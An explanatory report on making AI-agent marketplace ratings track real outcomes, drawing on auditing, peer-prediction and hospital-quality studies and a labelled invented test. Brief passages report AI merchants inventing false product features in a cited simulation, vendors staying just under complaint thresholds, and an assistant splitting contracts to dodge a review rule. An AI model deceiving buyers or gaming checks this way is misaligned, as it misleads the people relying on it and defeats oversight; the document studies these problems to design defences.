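The best evidence for random checks comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required highly polluting plants to have an annual audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to measure the plant's air and water pollution on three visits and report to the state regulator. Auditors needed a certificate, could lose it for false reports, and could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row.

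These safeguards didn't work well. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit, while the estimated cost of a proper audit at a textile plant, the most common type of plant, was about 40,000 rupees. Auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment involving 473 plants. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

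- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool, on average 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

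Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings at 75–100% of the legal limit, auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings at 75–100% of the legal limit, independent checks | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of readings within the limit in auditors' reports, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

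Under the old system, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit for airborne particles, but the independent readings showed that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, the new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring more honest auditors.

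About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than plants under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and air pollution didn't clearly change. A few very dirty plants under the old system contributed to the difference, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

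The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which was indistinguishable from zero. Pollution fell mainly at the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to face severe penalties if reports were accurate. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

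Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. They can't say how much each of the four changes contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the plants under the new system when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. The experiment also ended after two years, and the colleges might have started to collude with the auditors if it had run longer.

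#### What this suggests for agent marketplaces

Ratings deserve little trust when the raters rely on the party they are rating to give them work, even if they hold a certificate they could lose. An agent marketplace would have the same problem if a translation vendor chose and paid the body that certified its checks on suppliers. The Gujarat result suggests that the marketplace should assign the certifier, pay it from a fee on all jobs, and recheck some of its work.

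The comparison is weaker for ordinary ratings. The shop owner's assistant works for her, so the vendor can't fire it for a bad rating. It gave five stars because it didn't see the error, so more independence from the vendor wouldn't have helped. Plants are also hard to move or rename, while an agent's owner can open another account. Two colleges with the same instruments should get similar pollution readings, but lawyers can disagree about a clause. If an AI auditor and the AI that rechecks its work run on the same model, both may miss the error.

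A random check by a lawyer would still address the shop owner's problem more directly than a better rating form. The lawyer could find a faulty clause within days of delivery, before any dispute. But serious errors are rare, so a few checks do little to deter careless vendors.

Suppose a vendor can save €6 per contract by skipping its legal review, but skipping it raises the share of contracts with a serious error from 2% to 10%. If the marketplace has lawyers check 2% of contracts and they find every error, skipping the review raises the chance of a penalty by only 0.02 × 0.08 = 0.0016, so the penalty must be at least 6/0.0016 = €3,750 to make skipping unprofitable. If the marketplace could check whether the vendor had done the review on the same 2% of contracts, a penalty of 6/0.02 = €300 would be enough. But the vendor might then run a superficial review just to pass the check.

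### Paying raters for honest reports

A marketplace could also pay raters to be honest and careful. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposes a method called *peer prediction*, which turns each rating into a forecast of what another rater will report and pays the rater according to the forecast's accuracy. Simply paying a bonus for agreeing with the next rater encourages people to hide unusual experiences.

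An example from Miller and colleagues also applies to translation vendors. Half the vendors are good and give clients a good experience 85% of the time. The other half are poor and do so 45% of the time. After a client has a good experience with an unknown vendor, the chance that the next client has one too is 71%. After a bad experience, the chance is still 54%, so a client who gets a bonus for matching the next report should falsely report "good".

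Under peer prediction, the client reports only "good" or "bad". The marketplace works out the forecast and pays the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the next report:

| Client's report | Next client reports "good" | Next client reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" (71% chance that the next is good) | ln 0.71 = −0.34 | ln 0.29 = −1.24 |
| "Bad" (54% chance that the next is good) | ln 0.54 = −0.62 | ln 0.46 = −0.78 |

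If other clients are honest, a client who had a bad experience expects a payment of −0.69 for reporting it and −0.75 for claiming it was good, so honesty pays slightly better. The marketplace can add a constant to every payment so that nobody owes money, and scale up all the payments to cover the cost of a careful check.

But honest reporting is a client's best strategy only if the other clients are honest too. If every client always says "good", each receives −0.34, more than honest clients get on average, and anyone who says "bad" receives less. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that this is a general weakness of peer prediction, since uninformative reports can earn at least as much as truthful ones.

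The method also can't correct an error that all the raters share. If every assistant misreads the liability clause, they honestly rate the translations as good, predict one another's ratings well and collect the bonus. An assistant that notices the error may lose money by reporting it. If it expects 90% of other assistants to say "good", it expects −0.64 for telling the truth and −0.43 for saying "good". Miller and colleagues compare this to a yes-man telling the boss what the boss is likely to think.

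*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applied peer prediction to language models and found that the method could resist deception without a stronger model to judge the answers. Its theorems cover only a single model deceiving alone, and the paper leaves collusion for further research. Copies of one model could cause the same problems as collusion without colluding.

A marketplace can avoid much of this problem if it has some independent information. Miller and colleagues point out that it could pay raters for predicting that information instead of one another's reports. For contracts, it could pay assistants for how well their ratings predict what a lawyer finds in the random checks. An assistant that noticed the bad clause would then earn more by reporting it.

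### Penalising vendors for complaints

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, apply the incentive to vendors. In their simulated market, AI merchants write product listings and can invent features to win sales. The marketplace sees only complaints, some of which satisfied customers file by mistake, and never learns which features are real.

The rule reduces a merchant's reputation by

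$$\text{penalty}=c\,(1+\lambda r)\max(0,\;D-\tau).$$

*D* is the merchant's complaint rate, and τ is a threshold below which complaints carry no penalty, because even honest merchants get a few. The constant *c* sets the overall severity of the penalty. The factor with *r*, the merchant's current reputation from 0 to 1, makes the penalty harsher for trusted merchants. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers check a trusted merchant's claims less closely, so each complaint represents more deception. With their λ of about 3.6, the penalty for the same excess of complaints is 4.6 times as large for a merchant with a perfect reputation as for one with none.

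They tested the rule with data on products from 3,350 brands and four language models from 2024 and 2025. In each of 30 versions of the market, 30 merchants competed over five or six rounds. Even when the merchants were told to be honest, 63–80% of the features they added under competitive pressure were false.

For all four models, the penalty gave the best results of the seven policies tested when the researchers counted both misled buyers and honest merchants' lost sales. Honest merchants kept all their sales under this policy, compared with 91% under a penalty proportional to complaints, 96% under the Beta model and 89% under the new rule without its threshold.

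However, the penalty alone hardly changed what the merchants wrote. It protected buyers mainly by reducing dishonest merchants' sales. Merchants became more honest when they also received a short note after their score fell, telling them to watch their reputation and sales and to reconsider recent behaviour. The note didn't mention honesty. When merchants kept it in memory, the rate of false features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 for the other two. Neutral notes sent at the same moments had almost no effect.

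A marketplace can reduce a vendor's sales, but the agent's owner has to add the note. Newer models may respond differently to a falling score.

Vendors can try to stay just below the threshold. Merchants that Yang and colleagues told to do this lied too much and lost their reputation anyway, but a vendor that calculated perfectly could get away with a fault rate of

$$f^*=\frac{m\,p_{\text{false}}}{p_{\text{det}}-p_{\text{false}}}.$$

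Here *p*<sub>false</sub> is the chance that a satisfied client complains, *p*<sub>det</sub> is the chance that a client with faulty work complains, and *m* is the fraction by which the threshold exceeds *p*<sub>false</sub>. In the main experiment, *p*<sub>false</sub> was 5% and the threshold was 7.5%, so *m* was 0.5.

For contracts, the result depends mostly on how long clients can complain. If, as before, hidden faults surface after 240 days on average, everyone who discovers a fault complains, and 5% of the others complain by mistake, then a vendor could have serious errors in 46% of its contracts without any penalty when the complaint window is 14 days, compared with 5% when it is 180 days. Penalties are also unreliable if the complaints are, and a rival with many fake accounts could file false ones, which the experiment didn't test.

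A marketplace could instead make vendors pay for losses that clients can prove, since liability did much better than reputation in the credence-goods experiments.

### Caps on what a score can unlock

*AgentValve* assumes some scores will be wrong and limits how much money depends on them. Each agent extends to others a limited amount of trust, measured in money. A payment goes through only if enough unused trust connects the buyer to the vendor, directly or through other agents. The system reserves that trust until the buyer gives feedback. Good feedback releases it and adds new trust equal to the payment, while bad feedback removes it permanently. If the buyer gives no feedback, the system eventually releases the trust without adding more.

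If honest agents have extended $20 of trust to a group of fake accounts, no more than $20 of their payments can be at risk, however many accounts the group opens. The group can't raise this limit by praising or paying its own members. The limit held in tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, and approving a common payment cost about $0.04 to $0.21. The limit depends on an initial set of trusted agents being honest.

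The cap covers only the payment, not later losses. If the translation cost €40, *AgentValve* could limit the loss on the payment to €40, but the bad clause cost the shop owner €9,000. The feedback her assistant gave a minute after delivery would also have qualified the vendor for another €40 of trust.

A marketplace could instead base the cap on how much a failure might cost. A good general score might be enough to win a job translating emails, while any contract that could cause a loss above €1,000 would also need a lawyer's check. This stops a buyer from relying on the score alone when an error would be expensive, though it doesn't improve the score itself. An assistant that prioritized quick delivery could get around the rule by understating the possible loss or splitting one contract into several small jobs.

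### The principal's time, privacy and small vendors

An assistant may buy services a hundred times a day. If its owner had to spend a minute confirming each purchase, she would lose an hour and forty minutes and probably start approving everything without reading it. The marketplace should ask her only about a random sample of small jobs and every job where a failure would cause a large loss.

Low-priced jobs can't cover the cost of expensive checks. *Anduin* reports that independent evaluators may charge a minimum of about a dollar, while the median payment in its data was one cent.

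Outcome reports can expose information that principals would rather keep private. A lawyer has to read the shop owner's contract to check the liability clause. If the owner reports her loss on a public ledger, her supplier could see it while they are still in dispute. Proof of payment can reveal which vendors she uses and how often. The marketplace could keep individual reports private and publish totals, though a total of one loss among three clients may still identify her. *AgentReputation* mentions cryptographic proofs that reveal less, but they need more computing, and adding random noise to protect privacy weakens the evidence.

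Small vendors may find the checks hardest to afford. If a lawyer's review costs €150 and the marketplace requires 20 reviews before it publishes a score, each vendor must pay €3,000. That is €3 per contract for a vendor with 1,000 contracts, but €60 for one with 50, which is more than the €40 price of a translation. A fee on all jobs, paid into a central pool like Gujarat's, would spread the cost. It would also let owners open weak vendors at everyone else's expense, so the marketplace would need to limit how many new vendors each owner could open.

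Deposits and entry fees create a similar problem. A new vendor in *AgentValve* pays a non-refundable fee equal to its starting limit, so it would have to pay €400 to take a €400 order straight away. It can start with smaller jobs and earn more trust, but its record on those may be a poor guide to its work on contracts. A vendor that earns €40 per job would also struggle to raise a €3,750 deposit against serious errors. Gatta and colleagues suggest that very large deposits could even make cheating more attractive, if tying up the money costs more than honest work earns.

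For legal translation, a marketplace could start by recording the task with every rating and, a year later, asking a random sample of principals about their losses. It could also charge a fee on all contracts to pay lawyers to check a small number of translations. These checks would find errors sooner and show which assistants' ratings predict what the lawyers find. The marketplace could delay large penalties until it knows how often its checks are wrong.

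### Which remedies reach which faults

| Fault in the score | Remedies that reach it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The rater can't judge the quality that matters | Random expert checks; the principal's report after a loss | Experts miss the error and no dispute reveals it |
| The rater rewards something the principal doesn't want | Confirmation by the principal; checks against the principal's written aim | The assistant answers in the principal's place |
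| The rating comes before the consequences | A later question to the principal; expert checks soon after delivery | The vendor has changed its model by the time the answer arrives |
| The score mixes different kinds of work | Separate scores by task | Each score rests on few ratings |
| Nearly all ratings are high, or unhappy clients stay silent | A random sample of principals; random checks | Vendors influence who replies |
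| The raters are fake | Proof of payment, weighted by the buyer's own payment history; caps on payments at risk | An attacker spends enough real money to look like a customer |
| Honest raters share an error | Expert checks; principals' outcomes; payment for predicting the experts' findings | The experts share the error too |
| The vendor chooses or pays its own checker | Random assignment; pay from a central pool; rechecks | The checkers begin to collude |
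| The vendor invents claims about its service | Comparison of claims with later outcomes; penalties for complaints | Clients never discover that the claims were false |
| The vendor starts again under a new name | Deposits; entry fees; low limits for new accounts | Honest newcomers can't afford to enter |
| The wrong vendor in a chain gets the blame | Task records that list suppliers; random checks at each handoff | Vendors leave suppliers off the list |

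## Test one marketplace's scores from start to finish

A marketplace needs to know where its scores stop tracking outcomes before it can choose among these remedies. Suppose a marketplace has 2,000 AI vendors that together translate 300,000 contracts a year at €40 each. This marketplace and all its figures in this section are invented. Results from real studies appear with the study's name.

### The plan

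Before anyone looks at a score, the testers write down the question they will ask clients 180 days after delivery: "Has a misunderstanding of this contract's terms cost you €100 or more?" A vendor's outcome is its *loss rate*, the share of its clients who answer yes. In the same plan, the testers write down how they will group vendors, how they will handle clients who don't answer, and which results would lead to changes.

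They rank all the vendors by unrounded score, divide them into quarters, and draw 50 at random from each. If they drew 50 from each half-star band instead, the few vendors with poor scores would make up a far larger share of the sample than of the market, and the correlation would probably look too high.

The marketplace then sends each of the 200 vendors 60 contracts chosen at random. That makes 12,000 contracts, or 4% of a year's trade.

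Some faults, like the shop owner's, take longer than 180 days to cause a loss. Lawyers therefore also read four other contracts from each vendor and grade their legal accuracy, without knowing the vendor or its score. At €150 each, the 800 readings cost €120,000, or 40 cents for every contract the marketplace sells in a year. A second lawyer regrades some of the contracts to show how much the grades depend on the grader.

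The testers can first try the analysis in a simulated market. In *Diagon* (2026), AI agents post tasks for their principals and choose among bids partly by reputation. A benchmark measures the quality of the work they receive. Because the true outcomes are recorded, a mistake in the method would show up before anyone spends money on lawyers.

### The result

| Vendors by score (invented) | Score | Loss rate |
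|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 4.97–5.00 | 9.0% |
| Second quarter | 4.93–4.96 | 8.9% |
| Third quarter | 4.85–4.92 | 9.2% |
| Bottom quarter | 3.60–4.84 | 12.9% |

The testers rank the vendors once by score and once by loss rate, with the lowest loss rate first, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings. This *rank correlation* suits scores that are crowded near five stars, because it uses only their order. Here it is 0.20. To find the margin of error for a correlation *r* from *n* vendors, they calculate

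$$\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}},$$

which gives 0.203 ± 0.140, and convert both ends back into correlations. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.06 to 0.33, so the score could be almost useless or moderately helpful. With 800 vendors, it would run from 0.13 to 0.27.

The correlation of 0.20 is weak partly because the outcome measure is noisy. About 42 of each vendor's 60 clients reply, and luck has a large effect on how many of them report a loss. If the testers split each vendor's replies into two random halves, the loss rates in the halves correlate at 0.37. The reliability formula used earlier gives a reliability of 0.54 for the full set of replies. Dividing 0.20 by √0.54 gives 0.27, an estimate of the correlation between the score and vendors' true loss rates.

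The table shows a pattern hidden by the correlation, which is that scores track outcomes almost entirely because of the bottom quarter of vendors. The top quarter did no better than the second, with a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points on the difference. A buyer who only avoids the bottom quarter faces a loss rate of 9.0%, the same as a buyer who hires only from the top quarter. If a loss costs €1,000 on average, either rule saves about €10 per contract compared with choosing at random.

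The earlier formula for hiring the best of ten vendors predicts a better result. If vendors' true loss rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, it predicts a loss rate of 7.9%. But the formula assumes a straight-line relationship between score and outcome, which this marketplace doesn't have.

### Scores bunched at the top

If the testers had drawn only vendors with at least 4.85 stars, the correlation would have been about 0.01. *Range restriction* is the weakening of a correlation when a sample covers a narrower range of scores than the group of interest. Scores can also bunch up over time. Doyle, Graves and Gruber report in *Evaluating Measures of Hospital Quality* that the average score for how often US hospitals gave recommended care rose from 73.2 in 2005 to 97.8 in 2015, while the standard deviation fell from 10.4 to 2.4.

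A standard correction uses *U*, the standard deviation of scores among all vendors divided by that in the sample:

$$r_{\text{all}}=\frac{rU}{\sqrt{1+r^2(U^2-1)}}.$$

If scores vary four times as much among all vendors as in the sample, the correction raises a correlation of 0.05 to 0.20. But it raises the 0.01 in this example to only 0.04, because it also assumes a straight-line relationship between scores and outcomes.

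Corrections can also overshoot. Hiring researchers have long used them to estimate how well tests and interviews predict job performance. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that many of these corrections were far too large. The correction factors came from studies of job applicants, but about 80% of the studies they were applied to tested current employees, for whom range restriction is usually small. The revised estimate is 0.42 instead of 0.51 for structured interviews and 0.31 instead of 0.51 for tests of general mental ability, although newer data also contributed to some of the revisions.

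Sackett and colleagues recommend correcting for noise in the outcome first, and correcting for range restriction only with credible figures for the spread of scores both before and after selection. *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* replies that in practice this mostly means undoing the corrections. The marketplace can avoid this dispute because it holds every vendor's score and can include the low ones. A buyer who would never hire from the bottom quarter should use the uncorrected 0.01.

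### Outcomes that nobody observes

In ordinary trade, a marketplace learns how a vendor's work turned out only if somebody hired that vendor. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes the general problem of *selective labels*, where an earlier decision determines which outcomes can be observed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have turned up for trial.

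Suppose buyers considered vendors in the bottom quarter for 1,000 contracts, hired them for 200, and lost money on 12, an observed loss rate of 6%. If buyers had also hired them for the other 800, the loss rate across all 1,000 could have been anywhere from 1.2%, if none of those 800 lost money, to 81.2%, if all of them did, and the data alone can't narrow this range.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact estimates from such data under two conditions. Among cases that look alike in the records, whether a case is chosen must be unrelated to how it would turn out, and every kind of case must have some chance of being chosen. Buyers can easily break the first condition. For example, an assistant might pick a low-scoring vendor for a reason the marketplace's records don't show, such as the vendor's good work on a similar contract last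 year.

Researchers sometimes ask experts to estimate outcomes that can't be observed. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), experts estimate how patients would have recovered when treatment decisions made this impossible to observe. The lawyers have less to guess about AI vendors, because for another €40 they can have a vendor that wasn't originally hired translate the same contract, then compare the two versions. They still won't see any real loss from the second translation, because nobody signs it.

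### Harder contracts for better vendors

As with the heart surgeons, the hardest cases may go to the vendors with the best scores. Here is what that could do to the comparison between the top and bottom quarters:

| Loss rate (invented) | Simple contracts | Difficult contracts | Ordinary trade | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 6.0% | 15.0% | 11.4% | 9.0% |
| Bottom quarter | 8.6% | 21.5% | 9.9% | 12.9% |

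Vendors in the top quarter do better than those in the bottom quarter on both difficult and easier contracts. In ordinary trade, they look worse overall because 60% of their contracts are difficult, compared with 10% in the bottom quarter. Under random assignment, a third of every vendor's contracts are difficult, and the top quarter correctly ranks above the bottom.

Adjusting for difficulty helps, but it can mislead even when the records are good. In an example from Doyle and colleagues, two hospitals both readmit 5% of healthy patients and 30% of sick ones, when the national rates are 5% and 20%. If 10% of the first hospital's patients are sick and 90% of the second's are, the first has 15% more readmissions than the adjustment predicts and the second has 49% more, although any given patient would do equally well at either.

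Doyle and colleagues avoided this problem in emergency care. Where several ambulance companies serve the same area, chance largely determines which one collects a patient, and the companies favour different hospitals. Patients at hospitals that scored two standard deviations higher in patient surveys had a one-year death rate that was 0.6 percentage points lower in an ordinary comparison and 2.8 points lower in the comparison based on ambulances. For the score based on recommended care, the difference grew from 0.4 to 3.8 points. These estimates have wide margins of error and cover older patients in emergencies, but they suggest that the ordinary comparison hid most of the link between scores and survival.

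A fairer comparison can also confirm that a score fails to track outcomes. *Mortality Effects and Choice Across Private Health Insurance Plans* (Abaluck, Caceres Bravo and colleagues, 2021) studied the official star ratings of private Medicare plans for older Americans. In a plain comparison, an extra star was associated with a death rate 0.08 percentage points higher. The researchers then used plan closures, which forced members to switch, to separate the effect of a plan from the health of the people who choose it. This time an extra star was associated with a death rate 0.11 points lower, but the standard error was 0.12, so they found no clear link. Plans still seemed to differ a great deal in their effect on death rates. The estimates imply that a plan one standard deviation better lowers its members' yearly death rate by about 1.1 points, from an average of 4.7%.

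### Assigning some contracts at random

Random assignment solves both problems for the invented marketplace. Low-scoring vendors get as many contracts as high-scoring ones, and the contracts are equally difficult on average. The marketplace should conceal which contracts belong to the test, so that vendors don't take special care with them. It should also count refusals, because if some vendors turn down difficult contracts, average difficulty will again differ between vendors.

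Researchers have run similar experiments on real marketplaces. In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, Pallais (2014) randomly selected 952 of 3,767 applicants for ten-hour data-entry jobs on an online marketplace, hired them, and rated them publicly. Being hired and getting a more detailed rating both substantially improved workers' later employment. Under plausible assumptions, the benefits to the market exceeded the cost of the experiment. Assigning a share of contracts at random could likewise help good new vendors build a record.

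Principals would have to agree to be assigned a vendor at random, perhaps in return for a discount. Few sensible people would agree if an error could close their business, so the marketplace might exclude contracts that could cause losses above €1,000. The test then wouldn't measure principals' losses on those contracts, and the marketplace would have to rely on lawyers comparing several translations of each contract.

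The marketplace could instead shuffle the search results for some buyers, as in eBay's ranking experiment, and still let them hire whom they like. *The Power of Rankings* uses a similar field experiment, in which Expedia varied the order of its listings. Shuffling would serve the same purpose as the ambulance companies, since it steers similar buyers towards different vendors. It would need more contracts than direct assignment because many buyers will hire the vendor they would have chosen anyway.

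### Principals who do not reply

Even with random assignment, some people may not answer the testers' question, and they may have had worse results than those who do. Fradkin and Holtz (2022), in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, studied an Airbnb experiment on guests who had stayed at a place with no reviews and hadn't reviewed it after about eight or nine days. Airbnb sent some guests a reminder and offered others a $25 coupon for a review. The coupon raised the review rate from 24.2% to 37%, but many poor stays still went unreviewed. It also lowered the average rating from 4.5 to 4.4 stars. If the coupon didn't change what the other guests wrote, the extra reviewers gave about 4.3 stars on average.

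The testers can use the same idea to estimate what silent principals would have said. Suppose 50% of principals answer the first message, and 8% of them report a loss. Another 20% answer only after a phone call and an offer of €20, and 12% of them report one. If the remaining 30% resemble the reluctant group, the overall loss rate is

$$0.5\times8\%+0.2\times12\%+0.3\times12\%=10\%.$$

The loss rates in the results table include this adjustment. A wrong guess about the silent 30% has little effect on the correlation if it is equally wrong for every vendor, but a larger effect if unhappy clients of high-scoring vendors are especially likely to stay silent, for instance because those vendors offer refunds. The testers should compare reply rates across the four quarters and recalculate the correlation under several guesses.

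### Where the tracking is lost

The testers now replace the ratings behind the score, one change at a time, and compare each version of the score with the same loss rates. The new ratings come from the four contracts per vendor that the lawyers read. These are separate from the 60 used for the loss rates. If they overlapped, one unlucky client could worsen both a vendor's rating and its loss rate, which would create a correlation between them.

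| Ratings used (invented results) | Correlation with outcome | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Published score | 0.20 | |
| Published score without suspect raters | 0.22 | +0.02 |
| Agents' ratings of the four contracts only | 0.16 | −0.06 |
| Principals' ratings of those contracts on delivery | 0.17 | +0.01 |
| Principals' ratings after 180 days | 0.31 | +0.14 |
| Lawyers' ratings | 0.42 | +0.11 |

Dropping suspect raters hardly helped here. It could matter much more on the blockchains that Xiong and colleagues studied, where suspected Sybils wrote much of the feedback. Xiong and colleagues also found no significant correlation between the same agents' scores on different chains. Comparing scores this way takes very little work, and a marketplace whose vendors also sell elsewhere could do it before paying for a full test.

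The fall to 0.16 comes mostly from the extra noise in using four ratings instead of hundreds, and has little to do with the agents. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.2, the formula predicts a fall of this size. The testers need this row to compare agents, principals and lawyers on the same number of ratings.

Asking principals instead of agents on delivery day made almost no difference, since neither could see the legal errors. Asking the principals again after 180 days helped far more. Later ratings alone may not be enough, however. Suppose the testers also ask the agents again after 180 days and get a correlation of 0.17, because few principals had told their agents about a loss. The gain then depends on both asking later and asking the principal. Testers should try different combinations of whom they ask and when, because the order of the changes affects how much each one seems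 to contribute.

Chance also affects the differences between rows. To estimate how much, the testers can draw 200 vendors at random from their sample, allowing repeats, recalculate the table, and do this several thousand times. Suppose the margin is ±0.12 for the gain from asking principals later and ±0.15 for the further gain from using lawyers. The first gain is probably real, but the second might be due to chance. Lawyers may still be the better choice, because they can grade a contract within days of delivery.

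### What to do with the result

These actions would suit a correlation that the testers have already corrected for noise in the outcome. The cut-offs are rough.

| Correlation | Buyer | Marketplace | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero (below 0.1) | Ignore the score and look for a guarantee or an independent check | Stop ranking vendors by the score | Challenge advertising that presents the score as a sign of good results |
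| Moderate (about 0.2 to 0.5) | Avoid the lowest scores, but don't pay extra for the highest | Publish loss rates by score band, make the most useful repair and test again | Require the marketplace to publish the test, including the kind of work and the reply rate |
| High (above 0.6) | Rely on the score for routine work, but still get a lawyer for a contract that could ruin you | Keep some jobs for newcomers and repeat the test when vendors change models | Have independent testers check a sample |

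The invented marketplace has a moderate corrected correlation of 0.27, but its interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.45. The marketplace should start with changes that make sense at either end of that interval, such as asking a sample of principals about losses after 180 days. It shouldn't delist vendors for having 4.90 stars instead of 4.97, because the test found no difference between them.

A near-zero correlation between scores and outcomes matters little if vendors hardly differ. If all true loss rates lay between 9.5% and 10.5%, the shop owner should choose by price. But the same correlation would be a serious failure if the rates ranged from 2% to 30%, so the marketplace should publish the spread of outcomes along with the correlation.

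Regulators should be especially careful about tying payments to a score. The US government pays bonuses to Medicare plans with four or five stars, but Abaluck and colleagues found that the stars did not predict which plans keep people alive longer. The stars combine satisfaction surveys with measures of clinical care and leave out deaths, so they may still track something that members value. A regulator that wants to reward vendors for preventing losses should first test whether the score predicts losses.
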